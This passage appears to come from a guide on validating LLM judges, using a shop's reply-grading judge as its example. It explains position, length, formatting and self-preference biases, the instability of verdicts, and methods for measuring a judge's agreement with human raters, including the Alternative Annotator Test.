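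A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. Besides the multiple-choice questions, Chae and colleagues collected 876 real questions that people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o answered such questions and then graded its answers against the official ones as 1 or 0. Two of the researchers also rated answers to check the grading, and they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. The figures are shares of all the answers they checked.

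| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: correct | 61.2% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| People: incorrect | 0.9% | 27.1% | 28.0% |
| Total | 62.1% | 37.9% | 100% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, almost the same as the 88% in the shop's first calibration table, but it erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. It accepted only 3% of the incorrect answers (0.9/28.0), whereas the shop's judge missed 40% of violations. It rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8/72.0), so it put the share of correct answers at 62%, compared with 72% according to people.

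Many of the wrong rejections happened when the official answer was short. GPT-4o treated that answer as complete and rejected responses that went into more detail. It also rejected some correct responses that were less specific than the official answer. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it required answers to be "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official one without explaining how much detail was enough. The rare wrong acceptances included general answers that left out an essential name, such as the ministry responsible.

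The shop could run into the same problem if it gave the judge a model reply. A draft that correctly adds that the courier will collect the parcel might fail because the model reply doesn't mention a courier. It would be safer to give the judge the refund procedure as a list of facts, mark which ones every reply must include, and say that other accurate details about the refund are allowed.

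## Biases and unstable verdicts

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a judge errs, but not what its errors depend on. A judge is biased if something irrelevant to the criterion consistently shifts its verdicts, as when the shop's judge passes long apologies more often than equally sincere short ones. Its verdicts are unstable if they change when it grades the same reply again, for example from a pass on Monday to a fail on Tuesday.

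A majority vote over repeated runs can steady a verdict, but it does not remove a bias, which pushes every run the same way.

### Changing one feature at a time

The basic test for a bias, used in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), is to run the judge before and after adding the suspect feature and count how often the verdict stays the same. The shop could reformat 200 replies as bullet points and have the judge grade both versions for tone. A person would have to check that the edit doesn't change the correct verdict, since bullet points can make an apology sound colder.

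The direction of the changes matters too. If 30 replies go from violated to satisfied after the edit and 10 go the other way, the pass rate rises by 10 points, which is the estimate of the bias. The remaining changes may be instability, and grading the unedited replies twice shows how many changes to expect from instability alone. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), by Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, presents software that generates stress tests for any combination of judge and rubric.

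### Order of options

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, so a judge that ignored order would choose the first answer half the time. Their measure is the distance from that half:

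position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

The table shows eight of the judges. The last column is twice the bias, which is the minimum share of pairs decided by order, leaving ties aside. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so only pairs in which it picks the same position twice can move the first position's share of wins away from a half. A bias of 0.192 therefore means that order decided at least 38% of the pairs.

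| Judge | Position bias | Pairs decided by order, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38.4% |

The true shares could be higher, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can score near zero. Norman and colleagues conclude that small, cheap models tend to have the most position bias, but GPT-5.4-mini had much less than GPT-5.4. They had also predicted that three reasoning models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) would score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

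In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik found position bias of no more than 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 in the other study. The two studies may have used different prompts and measures, so a published figure is no substitute for testing one's own set-up.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair of responses in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times, which doubles the number of judgments. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

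### Length

Results conflict on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, and scored judges on a scale where 0 means no preference and positive values favour the longer answer. A Llama model and two Gemini models scored between 0.24 and 0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the concise version.

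The correlations are suspiciously small. Good answers often say more than bad ones, so even an unbiased judge would probably show some correlation with length. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces correlations of 0.01 to 0.02. All 21 judges had correlations at or below the bottom of that range, which may be related to how the study combined the two orders. Soumik's expanded answers are better evidence about individual judges, though they may contain more than padding. In Soumik's control with truncated answers, every judge chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, so even Claude Sonnet 4, which preferred concise answers, did not simply choose the shorter text.

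The shop's word limit removes much of the problem, because a program rejects any reply of 120 words or more before the judge sees it. Where length varies more, the judge's error rates for short and long responses need separate estimates.

### Style and formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than order in Soumik's tests. The style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the five judges, which mostly preferred text with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) to plain prose. The tests showed the pairs in both orders, so a preference for one position could not be mistaken for a preference for a style. If formatting is irrelevant to a criterion, the simplest remedy is to have a program remove it before the judge reads the response.

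Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias. One raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and could have been due to chance. These figures show that the verdicts improved overall, but not which bias the changes removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement of any combination, 71.0%, at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.

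Text that has nothing to do with the task can also raise a response's score.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave systematically higher scores to their own outputs and to those of other models in the same family. This bias matters to any company that buys its drafting model and judge from the same supplier. Researchers disagree about what causes it.

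Suppose the shop's judge is a Claude model that passes 90% of the replies drafted by another Claude model and 80% of those drafted by a competitor's model. The table lists three explanations for the difference and what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Cause of the gap | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-recognition | The judge detects its own or its family's writing and favours it | Other models' text gets no advantage, however familiar its wording |
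| Familiarity | The judge favours wording that it finds predictable | Equally predictable text gets the same advantage, whoever wrote it |
| Quality | The Claude drafts are better | People's labels show the same gap |

Predictability can be measured, because a language model assigns a probability to every next word. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research behind the competing explanations. An earlier study found that judges recognise and favour their own text, and later work linked the preference to how familiar the text is.

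The quality explanation is a fair objection to any raw comparison, since a model that judges well often writes well too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) addresses this objection by fitting a regression for each judge, which predicts the scores the judge gave other models from their accuracy on multiple-choice questions and their similarity to the judge. Similarity still predicted higher scores after controlling for accuracy.

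That is evidence that quality is not the whole explanation. It also fits familiarity better than strict self-recognition, because the judges favoured models other than themselves. But the regression for each judge had only 38 data points, and its high adjusted R² (0.87 to 0.92) comes from accuracy and similarity together, so it does not show how much similarity matters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also a poor measure of how well a model apologises.

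For soft constraints, it is therefore hard to rule out without human labels that the judge's preferred replies are actually better. If people passed 86% of the Claude replies and 80% of the competitor's, most of the judge's 10-point gap would reflect a real difference in quality. Using a judge from an unrelated model family avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, although models from different companies may still write similarly.

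### Which biases survive when the judge sees one reply

The studies of order, length and formatting mostly had judges compare pairs of responses. The shop's judge checks one reply against one criterion, so the order of options can't affect its verdict. DeShong and colleagues scored each response in its own prompt to avoid order effects. The layout of the prompt can still matter. Lee and colleagues found that some verdicts changed when they rearranged it.

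*Play Favorites* and *Great Models Think Alike* both measured scores, so the preference for related models' text clearly persists when judges score responses individually. The evidence on length and formatting is weaker. Lin's exam rubrics showed no length bias, but they came with official answers, which give a judge a firmer basis for grading than its impression of the text. Formatting may also matter less when the judge has no plain version to compare.

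A tone verdict is more exposed than most, because the judge has only its reading of the text to rely on. These are the likeliest effects on the criterion "The reply expresses regret that the gift arrived damaged and does not blame the customer":

| Feature | Likely effect on the verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Order of replies | None, if the judge sees one reply at a time |
| Length | A wordy apology may pass more easily than a brief, sincere one |
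| Formatting | A neatly bulleted apology may pass although customers find it cold |
| Related model's text | Stock sympathy, such as "I completely understand your frustration", may pass because the judge would write it too |
| Quality in other respects | A clear explanation of the refund may earn undeserved credit for tone |

Formatting is awkward to handle because it matters for some criteria and not others. A bulleted list doesn't affect whether a refund deadline is correct, but it does affect tone, so removing all formatting would hide something the judge needs to grade tone. The shop could remove formatting for the factual criteria and keep it for tone.

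The last row describes a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion spreads to others. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) offers two measures that can help detect it. The first tests whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on the separate parts of a rubric. The second includes a check on whether scores on supposedly different parts differ. The study found that many widely used judges did not apply their rubrics faithfully. If the shop's tone and refund verdicts rise and fall together in the judge's grading but not in the owner's, the judge is probably grading a general impression.

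### A regression that estimates several biases at once

Changing one feature at a time takes many edited replies. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose estimating the biases together from ordinary grading data. Their method is a generalised linear model, a form of regression that also works for scores and yes/no outcomes. Combining two of their formulas and adapting them to the shop's verdicts gives:

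logit P(satisfied) = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(drafter) + β₃(grader, drafter) + β₄(grader) × length

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). It turns probabilities into numbers without upper or lower limits, so that effects can be added. The terms are:

- β₀ is the overall tendency towards "satisfied".
- β₁ is the leniency of each grader, whether a judge or a person.
- β₂ is how good each drafting model's replies are, according to all the graders.
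- β₃ is any extra credit that one grader gives to one drafting model. A positive value for a judge and its own family suggests self-preference.
- β₄ is the effect of length on each grader's verdicts.

If length is measured in tens of words and β₄ is 0.2 for the judge, a reply with a 70% chance of passing at 60 words would have an 84% chance at 100 words, all else equal. That isn't necessarily a bias, since longer replies may be better. If β₄ is also 0.2 for people, the judge rewards length as much as they do. If it is 0 for people, the whole effect is bias. The shop could add terms for bullet points or headings in the same way.

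Dubois and colleagues estimate the terms with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each. In their example of self-preference, two judges each seem to favour the model they came from, but the ranges partly overlap, so the paper calls for more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

In another example, Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people and model judges was below zero, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict, because the people were more lenient. Alpha rose substantially after the researchers subtracted each grader's average leniency. A team with this problem should adjust its judge's strictness before rewriting its criteria.

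All of these examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased any real judge is. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also presents the method as a way to correct for biases, again with simulated examples. The software is free.

The regression also needs suitable data. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses a similar model for pairs, which in simplified form is:

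logit P(a beats b) = (qₐ − q_b) + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

Here q is the quality of each response, x is a feature such as length, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is the judge's preference for a position. In a test with a Llama judge, plain aggregation missed the best responses because the judge rewarded elaboration, but including the bias term recovered them.

But if every response has its own unknown quality, the judge's verdicts alone cannot determine c. Adding any number t to c and subtracting t × x from the quality of each response leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The shop therefore can't tell from the verdicts whether long responses win because they are better or because the judge is biased toward length. More verdicts from the same judge on the same responses won't help, so the shop would need human labels, or several versions of the same reply that differ only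 in length.

### Sources of instability

Some instability comes from random sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Identical runs can differ even at the most deterministic settings, and *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) cites variations in accuracy of up to 15%.

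Replacing the judge also changes the scores, as Pan and colleagues found on CFBench. Yang (2026) makes the same point in the title *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A team tracking its pass rate over several months should therefore record which version of the judge graded each batch, and regrade some old replies whenever the judge changes.

Stable verdicts can still be biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had the two largest position biases in Norman and colleagues' study, yet both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

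### The same verdict for different reasons

Shergadwala, of the business-software company Workday, tested whether a judge also gives the same reasons each time. The test used two invented personnel tools, one for writing performance reviews and one for career statements. Gemini 3 Pro turned the tools' instructions into yes/no questions, which people checked. Four judges answered the questions repeatedly, giving a justification and a verdict each time.

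The verdicts agreed in more than 99% of repetitions, for objective and subjective questions alike. To compare the reasons, a program took the core of each justification: the number it gave for a word count, the phrase it quoted for required wording, or the main assertion for tone and style. It then grouped the near-identical ones. Reasoning stability is the share of runs in the largest group:

reasoning stability = runs in the largest group / all runs × 100

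| Type of question | Reasoning stability |
| --- | --- |
| Finding a specific item in the text | Over 90% |
| Tone, style and other subjective qualities | 35% to 83% |
| Counting, such as words | As low as about 19% |

Only 19% of runs gave the most common number. A judge might count 140 words in one run and 165 in the next, and correctly pass the text both times if the limit is 200 words. The verdict looks reliable until a text comes close to the limit. Shergadwala recommends using code to check anything that code can verify, as the shop already does with its word limit.

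The subjective figures are harder to interpret. The program used a strict similarity threshold because it had to distinguish "155" from "156". For tone, the same threshold could count "the reply is warm" and "the reply shows kindness" as different reasons, although they are the same. Some apparent changes of reason may therefore be changes of wording. The test also left out conditional instructions, so it does not directly apply to the shop's rule about upset customers.

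Unstable reasons matter most when somebody acts on them. If the shop sends each failed reply back to the drafting model with the judge's explanation, the suggested fix may be a warmer opening in one run and a shorter apology in the next. If the shop uses only the verdict, the variation does less harm, but the explanation is still poor evidence of why the reply failed.

### Screening judges without reference labels

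Expert labels are expensive, so DeShong and colleagues tried to rule out bad judges before asking experts for any. They tested this on a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, and the researchers trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on three different amounts of this material. Five judges scored the trained models on 200 scenarios kept out of training, using seven measures. Three judges ran locally, and two were commercial services.

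The procedure has six stages:

1. Decide what to measure, and give anything with a checkable answer to code.
2. Look for missing, duplicated, constant or out-of-range scores.
3. Compare each local judge with the commercial ones, using the agreement between the two commercial judges as the standard. Keep the judge if it shows no detectable difference on at least four of the seven measures.
4. Check whether any judge favours its own family or the source of the training data, by comparing its scores with a control judge's.
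5. Check whether the choice between the two trained models depends on the judge.
6. Have experts grade independently and compare their verdicts with the judges'.

Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, matched the standard on six of the seven measures. No judge met the criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. Granite led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the difference did not meet the researchers' standard on any measure, and some of Qwen3-8B's responses had been cut off. One commercial judge reported invented facts where no other judge did.

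The rule in the third stage keeps a judge when the 95% interval for its difference from the standard includes zero. A smaller sample gives a wider interval, so a team could get more judges through by testing them less. DeShong and colleagues warn that failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that the judges are equivalent. The same caution applies to the result on family bias. Both trained models had also learned from Claude's writing, which may have made their styles more alike and reduced any preference a Qwen judge had between them.

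The sixth stage has not yet been carried out, so nobody knows whether the surviving judges are accurate. The commercial judges may share a bias, and a local judge with the same bias would pass every comparison with them. The earlier stages are still useful for finding broken scores and cut-off responses, which can be spotted without an expert.

### Google's guidance on auditing a judge

Google's October 2026 guidance combines several of these checks. It has three parts, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

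A team can check for unstable verdicts by grading the same outputs several times and calculating how much the scores vary. Google treats large variation as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous, although a high sampling temperature could also cause it.

Next, the team compares the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa. The team would still need sensitivity and specificity to see whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

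The third part is to use more than one judge. Using a separate judge for each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, should reduce the halo effect. Google also suggests running at least two models on the same output, so that a growing gap between their judgments reveals a problem without immediate human review.

According to Lagonsin, the guidance lists length, order and formatting as sources of bias but includes no test that varies them one at a time. The comparison with experts can reveal such a bias only if the calibration set varies in that respect. If all the shop's sample replies are short and plain, it won't learn how its judge treats long or bulleted ones. The shop could add long replies and bulleted replies, have people label them for tone, and compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each kind.

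## How closely judges agree with people

Google advises comparing a judge with human experts, which requires deciding how much agreement is enough. The most quoted figure, "over 80%", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It measures something quite different from whether a judge can tell that a reply sounds sorry.

### What the 80% figure counts

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 and human experts read two chatbots' answers to the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. GPT-4's verdict also counted as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. The paper measures agreement once with ties included and once using only the comparisons in which both graders picked a winner.

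| Comparisons counted | GPT-4 and people | People with each other | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, including ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Only those with two clear choices | 85% | 81% | 50% |

The widely cited figure comes from the second row. Leaving out ties removes many close calls and makes a random guess more likely to match a person's choice. If we correct for chance agreement as kappa does, GPT-4's agreement with people is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

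How ties are counted can change the agreement rate even more. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared generated interviews. In one set of comparisons, they gave the same verdict 30.5% of the time, but agreement rose to 86.5% when a tie counted as agreeing with any verdict.

Some judges also rarely call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 did so for only 4.25% of single-turn questions. When GPT-4.1 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 2,298 times and disagreed 1,102 times. This 68% agreement rate is well below GPT-4's 85% on MT-Bench, which also excludes ties.

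None of these figures measures agreement on tone alone. If tone decided one comparison in ten and the judge could only guess in those cases, it would still reach 85% overall by agreeing with people on 89% of the other comparisons. The shop also needs to assess each reply on its own, and a judge might correctly prefer the warmer of two replies without noticing that both are too cold to send.

### How well people agree with one another

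A judge can't be expected to agree with people much more than people agree with one another, and human agreement varies greatly with the task. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on 20 datasets. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha for some of them.

| What people judged | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Which of two generated videos is better | 0.04 |
| Whether a chatbot conversation is safe | 0.20 |
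| Whether a text is ironic | 0.20 |
| Moral questions | 0.38 |
| The quality of a summary | 0.60 |
| Whether a message to a chatbot is abusive | 0.72 |

An agreement score of 0.5 between a judge and people would be poor on abusive messages but remarkably good on irony. People hardly agreed with each other about the videos, so a judge had almost no shared opinion to match.

The closest match to the shop's tone criterion is a dataset in which four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots offered to queer teenagers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that pairs of experts agreed 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. The shop's own staff may well disagree about a fair number of apologies too.

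The comparison has to be fair, however. Suppose each person gives the correct yes/no verdict 90% of the time, and their errors are independent:

- Two people agree with each other 82% of the time.
- One person agrees with the majority of three others 88% of the time.
- A judge that is always right agrees with one person 90% of the time, and with the majority of three 97% of the time.

A judge that agrees with people's majority vote 88% of the time is exactly as accurate as the people themselves if they agree with each other 82% of the time. The judge's figure is six points higher because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to match than one person's answer.

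### Doctors as the yardstick

OpenAI's 2025 paper on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with individual physicians. Physicians gave yes/no verdicts on whether responses met criteria that groups of physicians had endorsed. The researchers used macro-F1 to measure how closely GPT-4.1 matched these verdicts and how closely each physician matched the others. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 overall and did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes.

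A score of 0.71 looks respectable here because the physicians often disagreed with one another, though it would look poor for checking a word count. The score also fits Rao and Callison-Burch's results for HealthBench. But each theme contains several criteria, so a judge can beat the average physician on a theme and still do badly on one of its criteria.

Agreement can vary by criterion. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study from Rwanda published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, compared language-model judges with clinicians on 11 criteria. The best judge matched the clinicians on four, and no judge matched them on demographic bias. A hospital that looked only at the average across criteria could miss that failure. The study's preprint calls human experts the gold standard for accuracy, fit to context and empathy, but also describes their assessments as inconsistent.

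Results look better on a more structured task. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, judges used an established rubric to grade summaries of medical records. The best judge, o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human raters and a median score difference of zero. Graders can check a summary against the record, but they have no such source text when grading empathy. The 0.818 figure covers the whole rubric, so the judge may have agreed with people more closely on some parts than on others.

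### Correlation is the easier test

Many studies report correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's even if the judge is consistently too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

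Han and colleagues, who work for the chip company NVIDIA, tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained annotators and each judge compared every answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The judges then had to pass two tests:

1. The judge's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. 36 judges passed.
2. The judge's average kappa with the three people had to be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with each other. 27 judges passed.

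Twenty-three of those 27 were within the human range, and four were above it. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases.

The second test is more lenient than it sounds. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and only five judges reached that, but judges with a kappa as low as 0.765 still passed. The standard deviation also comes from just three numbers, one for each pair of annotators, so a different three annotators could have changed the passing score considerably.

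The task was also easier than judging tone. The annotators had a reference answer for every question, and they had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial phase before they could continue. That probably helps explain why they agreed much more than the experts who judged emotional support.

### RAND's graders

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), compared five ways of building a language-model judge. The simplest gave the model the whole rubric in a single prompt. Another had a model rewrite the rubric, a third graded one item per call, a fourth split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and the fifth used the DSPy software to optimise the prompt automatically.

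The researchers tested these on 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Experts had scored all of them. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
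| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| One item per call | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Optimised prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | – | 0.187 | – |

On the essays, which experts graded from 1 to 6, an error of 0.134 is about two-thirds of a grade. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. With GPT-4.1, it was best or nearly best on every task, but weaker models sometimes did better with one item per call. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers, for example, fell from 0.263 to 0.155.

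RAND's test differs from the ones that showed separate calls help, so the results may not conflict. RAND combined scores on sub-criteria into an overall score, using weights that the researchers had fitted to artificial examples. The shop wants a separate verdict on each criterion, and RAND didn't measure how accurate those would be.

The comparison with people is a small pilot in which three non-experts graded the essays and three graded the biology answers. After statistical adjustments, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, where the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much. These results are a good reason to use a judge in place of untrained graders, but they don't show that the judge could replace one of the experts.

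An average error can also look small when a judge barely distinguishes between responses. With the optimised prompt, four of the five models had an error of exactly 0.188 on the DNA orders. The most likely explanation is that they gave almost every attempt the same score.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that asks directly whether a judge could take a person's place. It needs at least three people, and usually 50 to 100 examples that they have all labelled. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work for the shop and label 100 replies for tone, and the judge labels the same replies. The test then works as follows:

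1. Leave Ana out.
2. For each reply, calculate how often the judge's verdict agrees with Ben's and Chloe's, and how often Ana's does.
3. Give the judge a point if it agrees with them at least as often as Ana does. Give Ana a point if she agrees at least as often as the judge. If they are level, both get a point.
4. Divide each total by 100. The results are the judge's advantage probability, ρ(judge), and Ana's, ρ(Ana).
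5. Choose a margin ε to allow for the judge being cheaper. The recommended margins are 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
6. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) > ρ(Ana) − ε. If the result is statistically significant, the judge "wins" against Ana.
7. Repeat this for Ben and for Chloe, with a correction for running several tests.
8. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of people the judge wins against. The judge passes if this is at least one half.

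For example, suppose the judge is closer to Ben and Chloe on 8 replies, Ana is closer on 15, and they are level on 77. Then ρ(judge) is 0.85 and ρ(Ana) is 0.92, so the judge is 0.07 behind. With a margin of 0.2 the judge still wins, with a p-value of about 0.004. With a margin of 0.1 it doesn't, because the p-value is about 0.27. The judge can therefore win while being somewhat worse than Ana, and the shop has to decide how much worse it will accept.

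The test has a serious weakness when violations are rare. If all three people agree on all 100 replies and mark 10 as violated, a judge that marks everything satisfied would have an advantage probability of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for each person. With a margin of 0.2, the judge would beat all three people and pass the test without catching any violations.

Something similar happened with a real dataset of summaries. People gave 89% of them the top mark for consistency with the source, and the small model Mistral-7B also gave mostly top marks. It passed on consistency, even though its scores over the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer labels more weight in such cases. The shop should also check specificity separately.

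### Which judges pass

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With plain prompts, none of the models passed on MT-Bench, the source of the 85% figure, even with a margin of 0.2. But that dataset was small and had about two labels per comparison, so leaving one person out usually left only one other person to compare with.

Results also varied within datasets. In the dataset on emotional support for teenagers, all six models passed for sensitivity. One or two passed for each of five other qualities, and none passed for the remaining four. The qualities they failed on often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the context, as the shop's rule about upset customers does.

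The test requires the same people to label many of the same examples, which is often impractical. Omar and colleagues therefore developed a version that works when different people label different examples. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than about 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

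A judge that always chooses the more common verdict would find this version harder to pass. In the example with 10 violations, replacing one person with a judge that marks everything satisfied would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.46, and the judge would fail.

Judges using newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. That rose to 95 when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods, although choosing a method by its result makes passing easier. Results varied greatly by task, with every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness or hate speech.

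In one dataset, the task was to identify what small images showed. The correct labels did not depend on the annotators, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing reflected accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is reassuring, but tasks such as judging an apology may not have a right answer to check against.

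### Legal answers and noisy experts

Even experts with a detailed rubric can disagree widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams by beginning German law students. On a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

BenGER tests how well models solve German legal cases. To check its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers selected 45 solutions: 15 by people, 15 by people using AI and 15 by models. Three people graded each solution without knowing who had written it, and the person who had set the case graded it as well. The judge's correlation with the human grades was 0.76, and its kappa was 0.60.

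Nagl and colleagues then ran the Alternative Annotator Test on six judges. Two, from different companies, passed on human-written solutions. But the judge could not replace a reviewer on model-written solutions when the standard was the expert reference. A model writes all of the shop's drafts, so a judge that has passed on old staff replies still needs testing on the model's drafts.

The failure may partly reflect the small sample, since even a good judge could fail the t-test with so few examples. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least 30, and only 15 of the solutions came entirely from models.

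### When reasonable people differ

Every measure so far compares the judge's answer with a human verdict. If Ana and Ben accept "sorry again" at the end of a reply and Chloe considers it grovelling, the shop has to decide what the judge should have answered. Researchers take three main positions on this.

One is that a single label is correct and anyone who differs from it is wrong. That is true of the refund deadline. It can also be reasonable for matters of taste if someone, such as the shop's owner, has the authority to decide. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for this situation, which compares both the judge and the less expert people with one expert. For the shop, this would mean testing whether the judge matches the owner more closely than her staff do.

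Another approach is to treat the majority's verdict as correct. The Alternative Annotator Test effectively does this for yes/no labels, since Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under the test always gives the majority verdict. Following the majority cancels out careless mistakes but also discards minority opinions that may be right. Calderon and colleagues give the example of offensive language, where often only one annotator, a member of the targeted group, recognises the insult.

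Omar and colleagues simulated this problem with a larger and a smaller group of annotators who held different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They suggest testing each group separately, or using a stricter test that also fails "super-consistent" judges, which make the labels noticeably more consistent than people's are.

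The third position is that a judge should report how people's opinions divide, rather than a single verdict. If 60% of customers like a reply and 40% find it cold, a grade of "satisfied" leaves out the 40%, even though the shop would want to know about them.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) adds that even one person may consider both "satisfied" and "violated" reasonable verdicts. A form that allows only one answer forces that person to choose, and people may choose differently from a judge that is equally undecided. This can affect which judge is chosen. In an invented example, 60 of 100 replies are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. People forced to choose mark 30 of the 40 satisfied and 10 violated.

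| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 58 | 50 |
| Verdict on the 40 borderline replies | All violated | All satisfied |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 68% | 80% |
| Share of verdicts that are reasonable | 98% | 90% |

The lenient judge agrees with people more often only because it resolves borderline cases as they do, and it makes five times as many mistakes on the clear ones. Guerdan and colleagues found similar reversals in their experiments, where some of the best judges by one measure were among the worst by the other. To address this, they let people select every verdict they consider reasonable.

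*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan et al., 2024) argues that when people disagree on many examples, a judge can seem to agree with them about as well as they agree with each other, even if it does much worse than people on the clear examples. The paper recommends reporting results separately by how much people disagreed.

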